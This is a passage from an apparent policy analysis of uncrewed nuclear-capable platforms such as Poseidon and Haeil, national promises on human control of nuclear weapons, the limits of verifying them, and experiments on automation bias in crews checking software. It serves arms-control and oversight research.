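Some weapons could blur the distinction. A missile that can circle for hours before receiving permission to strike can leave its platform before a government has decided to attack. Russia says its Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours during a test in October 2025. If a government launched such a missile as a precaution and decided on the attack later, the missile would count as an uncrewed bomber under this test.

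### The benefit of staying in the air

The best practical advantage of uncrewed aircraft is that they have no crew to tire. Horowitz and colleagues put the longest B-2 missions at 40 hours, though in 2001 one crew flew for about 44 hours to bomb Afghanistan and then land on Diego Garcia. Breaking Defense reports 70 hours for that mission, which appears to include the flight home with a fresh crew. Uncrewed aircraft have stayed up for 80 hours, and with refuelling they could fly for several days, until they ran out of engine oil or something broke.

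A government might want this endurance because bombers in the air are harder to destroy in a surprise attack. If a patrol area is eight hours from base, each flight spends 16 hours flying there and back. The table shows how many flights it would take to keep one aircraft on patrol all week.

| Length of each flight | Hours on patrol | Flights needed per week |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 24 | 7 |
| 80 hours | 64 | 2.6 |
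| 160 hours | 144 | 1.2 |

Doubling endurance from 40 to 80 hours cuts the number of flights by more than half, because the aircraft spends a smaller share of each flight travelling. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that leaders could also use such patrols to signal to an opponent in a crisis, by keeping aircraft in its view for longer.

The cited 64-day record for a refuelled aircraft was set in the late 1950s by a Cessna 172 with two men on board, who took turns to fly and sleep over the Nevada desert. The record shows how long a simple engine can run, and that crew fatigue depends on the aircraft's design and the mission's difficulty. Two pilots in a B-21 with a place to sleep could also take turns, though not for a two-month patrol near enemy missiles.

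Longer patrols with nuclear weapons also increase the risk of accidents. Four aircraft on constant patrol would fly about 35,000 hours a year. If such aircraft crashed once every 100,000 hours, one carrying nuclear weapons would crash roughly every three years. The United States ended its own airborne alert in 1968 after two notorious accidents. For a country with submarines that can retaliate, the benefit of these patrols would not justify the risk.

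### States that fear losing their forces

Horowitz and colleagues expect countries to accept riskier automation when they doubt that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, as a government without secure submarines might. A country confident that it can retaliate gains little from an uncrewed patrol, but leaders who believe that an enemy could destroy their weapons on the ground within half an hour may see an accident every few years as the smaller danger. Small uncrewed aircraft would also cost less than bombers, though cheap ones would be easier to shoot down.

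The theory is plausible, but Russia's case shows that leaders' fears matter more than the size of their forces. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia has about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile, including some 700 on submarine missiles. That is ample for retaliation by most standards. They also write that Russian leaders have long believed American missile defences could one day make their retaliation ineffective.

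Russian officers have discussed an uncrewed nuclear bomber. In 2012 Lieutenant General Anatoly Zhikharev, who commanded Russia's long-range aviation, said Russia was considering a "pilotless" bomber, which Horowitz and colleagues say could arrive in the 2040s. In 2016 the newspaper *Pravda* quoted unnamed officials on an uncrewed version of a hypersonic bomber that would strike from space, but Russia has not confirmed this. An uncrewed bomber would clearly fail the test if it patrolled with nuclear weapons, but more than a decade after Zhikharev's statement, the only evidence for one is remarks about the distant future.

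### Poseidon and North Korea's underwater drone

Russia has gone much further with Poseidon (once known as Status-6), a nuclear-powered torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead and can cross an ocean by itself. President Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences. In late October 2025 he announced that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run for some time. Days later, Russia launched the Khabarovsk, a submarine built to carry the weapon. These are official claims about a weapon in testing, and Russia did not announce on either occasion that Poseidon had entered service. Kristensen and colleagues find that several of Russia's nuclear programmes are well behind schedule, which is another reason not to assume that Poseidon is ready in 2026.

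If a crewed submarine launches Poseidon only after the president has given an order, Poseidon is a delivery vehicle like a missile, and the human decision comes before the launch. The main difference is travel time. Based on a reported top speed of 70 knots, Horowitz and colleagues estimate that Poseidon would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait and 57 hours from the Barents Sea. A ballistic missile takes half an hour or less.

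That delay creates a problem that does not arise with a missile. The two governments might agree to stop fighting on the first evening, while the torpedo is still more than a day away from its target. If Russia cannot recall it, the agreement could fail when the weapon arrives. If Russia can recall it, the message must reach a vehicle deep under water, where radio hardly works, and an attacker could exploit the receiver. Launching from near Bermuda would cut the journey to between ten and eleven hours, but that still leaves time for both sides to decide they want to prevent the explosion.

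Poseidon would count as an uncrewed nuclear platform if Russia placed it near a foreign coast before deciding to use it. Horowitz and colleagues cite a report by H. I. Sutton, an independent analyst, of a launcher that would sit on the seabed. With no crew, such a launcher would also be an uncrewed nuclear platform while it waited for an order. Sutton's report does not show that Russia has deployed one.

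It is also uncertain whether Poseidon uses AI. A Russian news site suggested in 2016 that the torpedo might use it to evade the ships and aircraft hunting it. Sutton instead expects simple, reliable route planning. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon can select its own target. It could make its journey using only the kind of automation that has steered torpedoes for decades, with a better navigation system.

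North Korea claims to have a smaller weapon of this type, called Haeil ("tsunami"). State media reported several tests in 2023, including one in which the drone travelled 600 kilometres in just over 41 hours and another in which it travelled 1,000 kilometres in about 71 hours. Both tests imply an average speed of about 14 kilometres an hour, which would give South Korean forces many hours to find it. South Korea's military said the early claims were probably exaggerated or fabricated. In January 2024 North Korea announced a test of another version, Haeil-5-23. As of 2026, the public evidence that Haeil works as a nuclear weapon still comes mainly from state media reports, photographs and a parade.

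According to North Korean state media, Haeil can be launched from the shore or towed by a surface ship. Like Poseidon, it counts as a delivery vehicle if Kim Jong Un has decided on the attack before it leaves. North Korea fits the theory about insecure states better than Russia does, because its airfields and missile bases would be early targets in a war. In a crisis, it might therefore be tempted to send its Haeil drones out before deciding whether to attack, so that an enemy couldn't destroy them in port. Each drone would then be an uncrewed platform with a nuclear weapon and a very unreliable means of recall.

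### Uncrewed escorts

An uncrewed aircraft could accompany a nuclear-capable aircraft without breaking a rule that nuclear weapons travel with a crew. The XQ-58A Valkyrie, for example, has flown with an F-15E. It is not known to carry nuclear weapons, and its maker says its internal bay can hold about 270 kilograms, while a B61-12 bomb weighs roughly 370. If a Valkyrie flew ahead of an F-15E on a nuclear mission to look for radars or jam them, the bomb and the crew with the consent controls would both be in the F-15E.

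The same reasoning applies to the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fighter pilots are meant to direct in flight. The first two types, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. The Air Force plans to use them for conventional tasks, at first mostly with air-to-air missiles. They could one day escort the dual-capable F-35A, but escorting it would not make them nuclear-capable, which requires both the equipment and the certification to carry a nuclear weapon.

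The Air Force has also considered uncrewed escorts for the B-21. In December 2021 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, described a formation of up to five uncrewed aircraft under a pilot's control (Host, 2021). They would operate with the bomber but not necessarily fly beside it. By July 2022 Kendall doubted that the idea was worth its cost. A long-range bomber needs escorts with a similar range, and aircraft that can fly that far tend to be large and expensive.

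Dassault, which makes the Rafale, announced in 2024 that the uncrewed aircraft planned for the F5 version would be stealthy, carry weapons internally and have autonomous control with a human in the loop. It is expected to enter service by 2033. The F5 is to have a nuclear role, so the drone could fly ahead of a nuclear raid to find or attack air defences. That use is inferred from the two programmes, and France has not announced that the drone will carry a nuclear weapon. On present plans, the drone is an escort, which is a permitted role.

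Escorts can still affect a nuclear mission. Each needs a data link to the crewed aircraft, which gives an enemy another signal to detect and another way to send false information. The Air Force's rules on frequently updated software would let the crew use an escort's data but would not allow that data to be fed to the weapon. If an escort attacked a radar by mistake, the defender might take the attack for the start of a nuclear raid, even if the bomber behind it had already been ordered to turn back.

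A harder case would be an escort that carried the nuclear bomb while a pilot in a nearby fighter held the consent controls. The pilot would be in the loop and could send the escort home over a short radio link, which is harder to jam than a satellite link thousands of kilometres long. But the weapon would be on patrol with nobody aboard the aircraft carrying it, and if the fighter went down, the escort would have to fly home on its own. This arrangement belongs with uncrewed bombers when judged by the point at which the weapon leaves human control. None of the escort programmes described here has announced such a plan.

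## What governments have promised about human control

Governments' published promises about human control mostly concern decisions. They do not name particular aircraft or submarines, or functions such as steering. Two promises that sound alike can cover very different amounts of the software on board. For example, if an escort aircraft carried a nuclear bomb while a pilot in another aircraft held the consent controls, whether this broke a government's promise would depend on the wording.

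### The American, British and French promise

The broadest explicit promise about nuclear weapons is one sentence in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Saalman quotes. The United States promises to keep a person in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers work done before the president decides, such as judging whether a radar has really detected missiles. "Executing" covers what the forces do afterwards. Because the promise also applies to ending nuclear use, people must take part in calling off an attack.

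*Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview with two former officials, describes how the sentence came about. Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House in 2021, suggested a public statement that the United States would not use AI for nuclear decisions. He recalls that defence officials found the idea odd, and that it got into the review almost because they had more pressing business. McGuire thinks people misread the promise when they take it to mean no AI in NC3. He expects AI to be useful throughout early warning and detection, and wants only the decision to use nuclear weapons kept for the president. His reading is narrower than the wording suggests, and a later administration could adopt it without changing the text.

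The promise still appears to stand. General Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, repeated the sentence to the Senate in March 2025, according to Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026). A nuclear posture review could have confirmed or replaced the promise, but the Trump administration did not publish one that year. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that a Pentagon spokesperson had since denied any change in policy and said that a decision to use nuclear weapons still needed a human in the loop. If Vaddi's paraphrase is accurate, the spokesperson confirmed that a human must be involved in the decision but did not mention the work that informs it.

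Britain and France adopted versions of the promise in 2022. A working paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, applies the promise to actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) quote this phrase in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* and point out that states have yet to explain fully which actions it covers. There is no public sign that either country has withdrawn its promise. On a British submarine, the promise should mean that a person, not software, judges whether the government still exists before anyone opens the letter of last resort.

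The US Congress has also adopted a policy that deals more directly with the equipment. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Hays quotes, says that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The policy covers the working of weapon systems, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the "principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. Vaddi takes the last phrase to mean that any commander with delegated authority must also be in the loop. The phrase fits the keys and consent switches on submarines and bombers equally well.

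The provision is law, but it is a policy statement that uses the word "should", which makes it hard to enforce. In 2023, members of both houses of Congress introduced a stricter bill that would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control.

### What the United States and China have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The quotation comes from the White House, and China's official summary made the same point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). Vaddi would not call this an agreement, but he considers it a success that the same sentence appears in both governments' accounts. The sentence is much narrower than the American promise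 of 2022, which also covers the work before the decision and the acts that carry it out.

China uses different wording in its own documents. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, it called for human control of "relevant weapon systems" and for efforts to ensure that people could suspend them at any time. In its arms control white paper of November 2025, China again called for all relevant weapon systems to be under human control, "to prevent unauthorized actions", and said that people should bear ultimate responsibility.

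Saalman sees the return to the older wording as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change, since that wording does not single out nuclear weapons. The concern is fair, but the older wording is also broader in one respect. As a promise about weapon systems, it could apply to how a missile submarine or an H-6N bomber works, while the 2024 statement concerns a single decision. Whether it does apply depends on which systems China considers relevant, and China has not specified them. China is not known to have withdrawn the 2024 statement.

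The talks of autumn 2026 have produced broader, less detailed language. After Xi met President Donald Trump at the White House in September, the Chinese government affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The US government announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds no means of enforcement or verification in either.

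Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a declaration with President Vladimir Putin, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and they planned a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports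 Xi saying only that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control.

Bessent's version, taken literally, is the broadest because it covers conventional as well as nuclear force. It is also the least well documented, because it rests on one official's spoken summary. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every attack, or only that a person switched the system on.

### Russia, India and Pakistan

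Russia has taken no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces, according to Su and colleagues. The closest it has come is a December 2024 interview with Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based missile forces but not its submarines or bombers. He called it "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons, because even the AI his forces were introducing for routine work had not been fully studied. This is a judgment about the current technology, which he or his successor could revise as the technology improves. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has argued that it is inappropriate even to discuss the "forms and degrees of human involvement".

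India told the same UN talks in May 2025 that human judgement and oversight are essential in the use of autonomous weapons. It wanted any rules to exclude weapons already in use with a person in or on the loop. But the talks concern conventional weapons, and Saalman reports that Indian envoys have refused to discuss AI in connection with nuclear weapons. India's 2003 nuclear policy gives the Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, the sole power to authorise nuclear use. That implies a human decision, but India has made no promise about the role of software.

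Pakistan, unlike China and India, has endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action, a statement on military AI that stresses human control over the use of nuclear weapons and has the support of 63 countries. Otherwise, Pakistan has mostly discussed military AI without mentioning its nuclear forces.

Some countries without nuclear weapons object to such promises. When the United States sought support for a declaration on military AI in 2023, officials from these countries questioned the clause on human control of nuclear weapons, and the updated text left it out. According to Su and colleagues, these officials feared that endorsing human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. In papers prepared for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, several such countries also raised the wider concern that AI could cause errors and speed up a crisis before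 anyone decides on nuclear use.

### Five functions under each wording

The table applies four of these texts to software on a submarine or aircraft. Its answers are interpretations of the published wording, because none of the governments has issued its own list.

| Function | US, Britain and France, 2022 | US and China, 2024 | China's white paper, 2025 | US Congress, fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
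| Steering | No, on any workable reading | No | Only if the vessel or aircraft is "relevant" | Only if it could weaken a safeguard |
| Data fusion | Yes, if the result informs a national leader's decision | No | Only if the vessel or aircraft is "relevant" | Only if it could weaken a safeguard |
| Emergency takeover | No | No | Only if the vessel or aircraft is "relevant" | Only if it could weaken a safeguard |
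| Route planning | Yes, if it shapes the options a leader sees | No | Doubtful, since a planning tool is not itself a weapon system | Only if it could weaken a safeguard |
| Weapon release | Yes | Not clearly | Only if nuclear weapons are "relevant", which is likely | Yes, people must act |

The 2024 statement restricts almost none of the software on board. A computer could hold a submarine at launch depth, identify the ships around it and plan a bomber's route, while a president alone decided whether to use nuclear weapons. Read strictly, the statement does not cover the release of a weapon either. If a president ordered an attack and software then dropped the bomb without the crew's consent, a human would still have controlled the decision to use it.

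In ChinaTalk, Vaddi describes a possible future in which a president approves one attack option and autonomous systems already near their targets carry it out without separate approval for each strike. He stresses that no American nuclear delivery system can do this today. McGuire says he would probably be comfortable, for the foreseeable future, with a clear rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons. He presents this as a possible further rule, so he evidently does not think the promise about the president's decision already includes it.

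The 2022 promise covers release, because dropping the bomb or launching the missile is critical to executing the order. It is less clear what else the promise covers. A submarine that cannot hold its depth cannot launch, so depth control is also critical in the ordinary sense, but nobody could approve every movement of the hydroplanes. The promise is workable only if "actions" means the steps in carrying out the order itself, such as authenticating it, giving consent and releasing the weapon. On that reading, the promise does not cover an autopilot that follows a person's orders on depth and course.

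The word "informing" could extend the promise to more of the onboard software. The same review lists five functions of NC3, the first of which is to detect an attack and establish what kind it is. For example, a missile submarine's sonar classifier might identify a torpedo, leading the captain to break radio silence and report an attack. That report may reach a president who is trying to judge whether a war has begun. The classifier would then have contributed to an action critical to informing the president's decision, so under the promise a person should have checked the sound before the captain sent the report.

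On an ordinary day, the same classifier only helps the crew avoid trawlers, so the promise does not apply to it. Whether the promise covers the software therefore depends on who uses its output, which the designers cannot know in advance. To deal with this, a crew could state in any such report which identifications came from software and whether an operator had confirmed them.

The case for applying the political promise to route planning is even stronger before an order is given. A president choosing between attack options would want to know how likely the bombers are to get through, and route software can calculate that chance. The promise is stricter here than the Air Force's safety rules, which exempt mission-planning software from nuclear certification, but it does not forbid the software. An officer who approves the plan satisfies the promise on paper, even if the officer cannot check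 the risk figures.

Most of the promises do not cover emergency takeover, because a system like Auto GCAS moves the aircraft for a few seconds and neither informs a president nor releases a weapon. The exception is China's 2021 paper, under which people must be able to suspend a relevant system at any time. A system that acts while the pilot is unconscious would not comply. China presumably did not intend to rule out a device that saves pilots, but a rule written in general terms can have that effect.

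Congress set a more practical condition, which engineers can test and which applies to AI anywhere in the nuclear forces. A learned autopilot would meet it if it ran on a computer isolated from the weapon, but would fail if it could alter a consent signal.

### Control for nuclear weapons, judgement for conventional ones

An F-35A can carry a nuclear B61-12 bomb on one mission and conventional bombs on the next, and the American standard for human involvement depends on the weapon. US officials speak of human control over nuclear use, but for conventional force they rely on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in effect since January 2023. The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

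Michael Horowitz, who also co-wrote the case for crewed nuclear bombers, helped draft the directive as a Pentagon official. According to Saalman, he explains that the drafters avoided the phrase "in the loop" because it suggests that someone supervises a weapon from launch to impact, which is nearly impossible. An advisory board to the State Department made a similar argument against "human control" in October 2023, citing guided munitions, which steer themselves after people launch them.

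Nuclear missiles also steer themselves after launch, so human control of nuclear weapons cannot mean control until impact either. The two standards differ at an earlier stage, in what a person must approve. Under a standard of judgement, an officer might approve a class of targets, such as any air-defence radar of a certain type within a set area for the next hour, and let software choose among them. A human in the loop would have to approve each attack.

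Saalman treats the directive, which is the looser standard, as covering only conventional weapons, and the 2022 promise as covering nuclear weapons. Even if the directive also applied to nuclear weapons, it would change little, because the "appropriate" level of judgement for them could hardly be lower than what the 2022 promise and the surety rules already require.

The aircraft itself is the harder problem, because the F-35A can carry conventional or nuclear bombs. If the Air Force gave it software that could select conventional targets within limits set by a person, the Air Force would have to switch that function off before a nuclear mission or prove that it could not affect the nuclear weapon. An opponent watching on radar could not tell which kind of bomb the jet was carrying, so it would not know which standard of human control applied.

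Promises about human control of nuclear weapons don't cover conventional attacks, even those that damage an opponent's nuclear forces. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. If software on an American fighter picked an early-warning radar from an approved class of targets, only the standard of judgement would apply, even though the strike could partly blind an opponent who already feared a nuclear attack.

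Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes addressing a similar gap in cyber warfare by allowing only humans to start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear command systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The same rule would make sense for bombs and missiles, but it would work only if someone told the pilot which radars belong to the early-warning network.

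### What an outsider could check

None of these promises includes inspections. Neither the United States nor China has explained how their November 2026 understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Satellites can count silos, submarines in port and bombers on a runway, but they cannot show whether a crew's consent switch still works. A government could bypass the switch with new software, and the aircraft would look the same. An inspector allowed on board could at least see that a bomber has seats and separate consent controls. Tracing the signals from those controls to the weapon would be much better evidence, but few governments would permit it, because the knowledge could help an enemy disable the weapon.

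Even with access to the source code, an inspector would need to know that the aircraft runs the same program. The inspector could check this with a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. If the inspected program and the one on the aircraft have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. American reviewers already compare nuclear-critical programs bit by bit, but they work within the government that owns the aircraft. A foreign inspector would have to trust the equipment that reads the aircraft's memory, and the owner could load a different version after the visit. If the program contained a neural network, a matching hash would also not show how the program behaves.

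Outsiders have only indirect evidence, such as laws, budgets, published safety rules, officials' testimony and what crews do in exercises. This evidence supports the American promise better than the others. Saalman finds that the United States has published the most official material on AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second. Any claim that a person must approve a launch from a Chinese submarine rests on general statements and analysts' inferences.

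The planned US-China incident channel could help after an accident, though it would not verify a promise. If an uncrewed escort attacked a radar by mistake, its owner could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack, but the other side would have to decide whether to believe it. Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

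Governments could also make their promises more precise without allowing weapons inspections. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy. They could begin by stating, for each of the five functions in the table, whether a person must approve the software's action, must be able to stop it, or need not be involved. This list would reveal little about the software. It would be hard to verify, but a leaked manual or an accident investigation could show that it was false, whereas a phrase like "relevant weapon systems" is almost impossible to disprove.

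## How well a crew can check the software it relies on

Governments promise that a person will approve any use of nuclear weapons, but this approval guards against software errors only if that person can recognise them. Suppose a submarine's software labels a sound as a trawler. To check the label, the sonar operator needs information from outside that software, such as the sound itself. The operator also needs time to listen, the skill to tell a trawler from a submarine, and the authority to reject the label.

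These four conditions all have to hold at once. If each held independently in 90% of cases, all four would hold in about 66% (0.9⁴).

### What a weaker check costs

The errors that get past a crew depend on the software and on the crew:

errors left = software's error rate × (1 − share of errors the crew catches)

In an invented example, the software is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases. A crew that catches 80% of these errors misses ten, while a crew that catches 40% misses thirty. Testing the software alone would not reveal this difference, because both crews use the same software.

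Better software can let more errors through if the crew checks it less carefully. If engineers cut the software's error rate from 5% to 2% but the crew's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the share of cases that end in an error rises from 1% to 1.2%.

Distrust also causes mistakes. A crew that catches 80% of the errors but overrules 2% of the correct answers adds mistakes in 1.9% of cases. Its total error rate is then 2.9%, almost as high as the inattentive crew's.

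### Experiments with an aid that is usually right

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that told them what needed attention. Eighty student volunteers, half in each group, used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. The researchers told those with the computer that it was very reliable but could be wrong, and that the gauges were always right.

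According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, compared with 3% for students without it. Researchers call such misses errors of omission. Following a wrong instruction is an error of commission, and students with the aid did this about 65% of the time, although their instruments contradicted the instruction.

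*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment and gives a fuller account of the aid's effect. The table uses the report's averages, with some entries calculated by subtraction.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
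| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid therefore led to about 11 more correct responses on the events where it worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. It helped overall, although the paper's abstract emphasises the 12 failures, on which students without the aid did better. If a mistake on one of those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on the others, the aid would have done more harm than good. Whether such an aid helps on an aircraft depends on what it tends to miss.

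The participants were students with a few minutes' practice, and an aid that fails on 12 events in 100 is less reliable than most cockpit equipment. But professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes a simulated airline flight in which the computer falsely reported an engine fire. Five other indicators could have confirmed or ruled out a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

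In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that some professional pilots later "remembered" seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. A crew may therefore sincerely tell accident investigators about a check that nobody made. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

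Other research suggests that people check better when they are doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while many of the nine used paid online workers with little reason to take care. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants also corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work.

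### Cadets, soldiers and sonar analysts

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

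People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after an AI advised them, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge makes them aware of its limits.

But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to accept help. The survey is therefore better evidence of people's willingness to rely on AI than of how well a trained crew would check it.

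A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets got 77% of their practice answers right, against 52% for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%.

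Those percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the chance of following it at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. In the earlier formula's terms, the cadets caught about 92% of the errors. The students in the 1999 experiment caught only about 35%, but they were busy with another task when the wrong prompt arrived. The cadets had committed to an answer before they saw any advice.

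Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as aversion to algorithms. This probably overstates the distrust, because the analysis seems to include trials in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice and needed no change. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine possible conditions, which would give about 524 trials with advice, and the analysis counts 516. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

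The cadets may have done better because of their training, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because the two surveys took place three years apart and the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways too. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, which may matter more on a quiet patrol, when the main danger to the crew is a contact that the software never reports.

Serving soldiers can also trust software too little. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting aid. The researchers found strong evidence that participants resisted its advice, especially when an attack could cause heavy collateral damage. People may therefore become more sceptical as the stakes rise, but the participants were not under attack and the study concerned conventional targets.

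The closest evidence for a tired crew comes from a US Navy laboratory. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* (2025), Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues kept 36 active-duty personnel awake for more than 24 hours. All were trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. They first did a simulated search alert and without help, then did three with software that marked possible targets but missed some real ones and marked some harmless objects. As they grew more tired, their accuracy with the software stayed stable, but they trusted it less and became worse at judging when their own answers were right.

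This combination is worrying for a crew, because a person who can't tell a good judgement from a bad one doesn't know when to ask for a second opinion. However, the experiment does not show that the software protected the sonar-image analysts from fatigue, because nobody did the search both tired and without help. None of these experiments tested bomber crews or submariners on an SSBN.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

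During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The software misidentified the first, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, and the second, a US Navy F/A-18 shot down on 2 April, as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe the shootings as a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error and established practice favoured leaving the system on its automated settings.

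Britain's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery crew could not easily check the software's classification of the aircraft. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct view of the wider air picture. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training covered general types of threat but not how to spot a false alarm, and it taught them to fire early and trust the system. They had the authority to hold fire, and the inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

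Automation bias therefore explains only part of the Patriot case. The requirement for human approval was met but achieved very little, because even an unusually sceptical crew would have had almost no independent information and would have had to risk their own lives on a suspicion.

Kahn and colleagues offer the USS Vincennes as the opposite case, saying that the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of Iran Air flight 655 as an airliner. The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack. Under stress, they misread or ignored the better information. Training a crew simply to distrust its software would have helped with the Tornado but made an error like that on the Vincennes more likely.

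### Lin's argument and the case for automation

Lin argues that some of the risk in putting AI into nuclear forces is inherent in machine learning. Advanced models are opaque, and they find only statistical patterns, which do not explain why something happened. Bad data produces bad answers, and a user can recognise these only by comparing them with a known truth. A model is also no better prepared than a person for a situation that nobody foresaw.

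Lin's best example dates from November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer and it displayed a Soviet missile attack. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have called the attack real, because a realistic exercise tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. Officers were able to reject the warning because they had sources outside the computer. They contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that the stations had detected nothing.

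The example doesn't distinguish machine learning from other software, however, because conventional software raised the alarm in 1979. Conventional software also caused the B-2 crash on Guam and the F-22 failures at the International Date Line. A pilot with ten seconds to act can't read a flight computer's ordinary code any more easily than a neural network's weights. Ordinary code differs mainly in that engineers on the ground can trace a fault in it, correct it and show that the correction works.

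Lin proposes five principles:

1. Humans remain the most important element of nuclear command, and governments should say what these people actually do. If an automated chain gives a leader a recommendation and no other information, the leader is "in the loop" but can't judge it.
2. The risk of an AI system depends on the forces around it. A false warning is more dangerous to a country that plans to launch its missiles before an attack can destroy them.
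3. Countries are unlikely to agree on limits to AI in nuclear forces, because they could not verify them.
4. Each country can reduce the risks of its own AI by choosing suitable uses.
5. AI can strengthen human control in some jobs, for example by flagging worrying information about people with access to nuclear weapons, for others to review.

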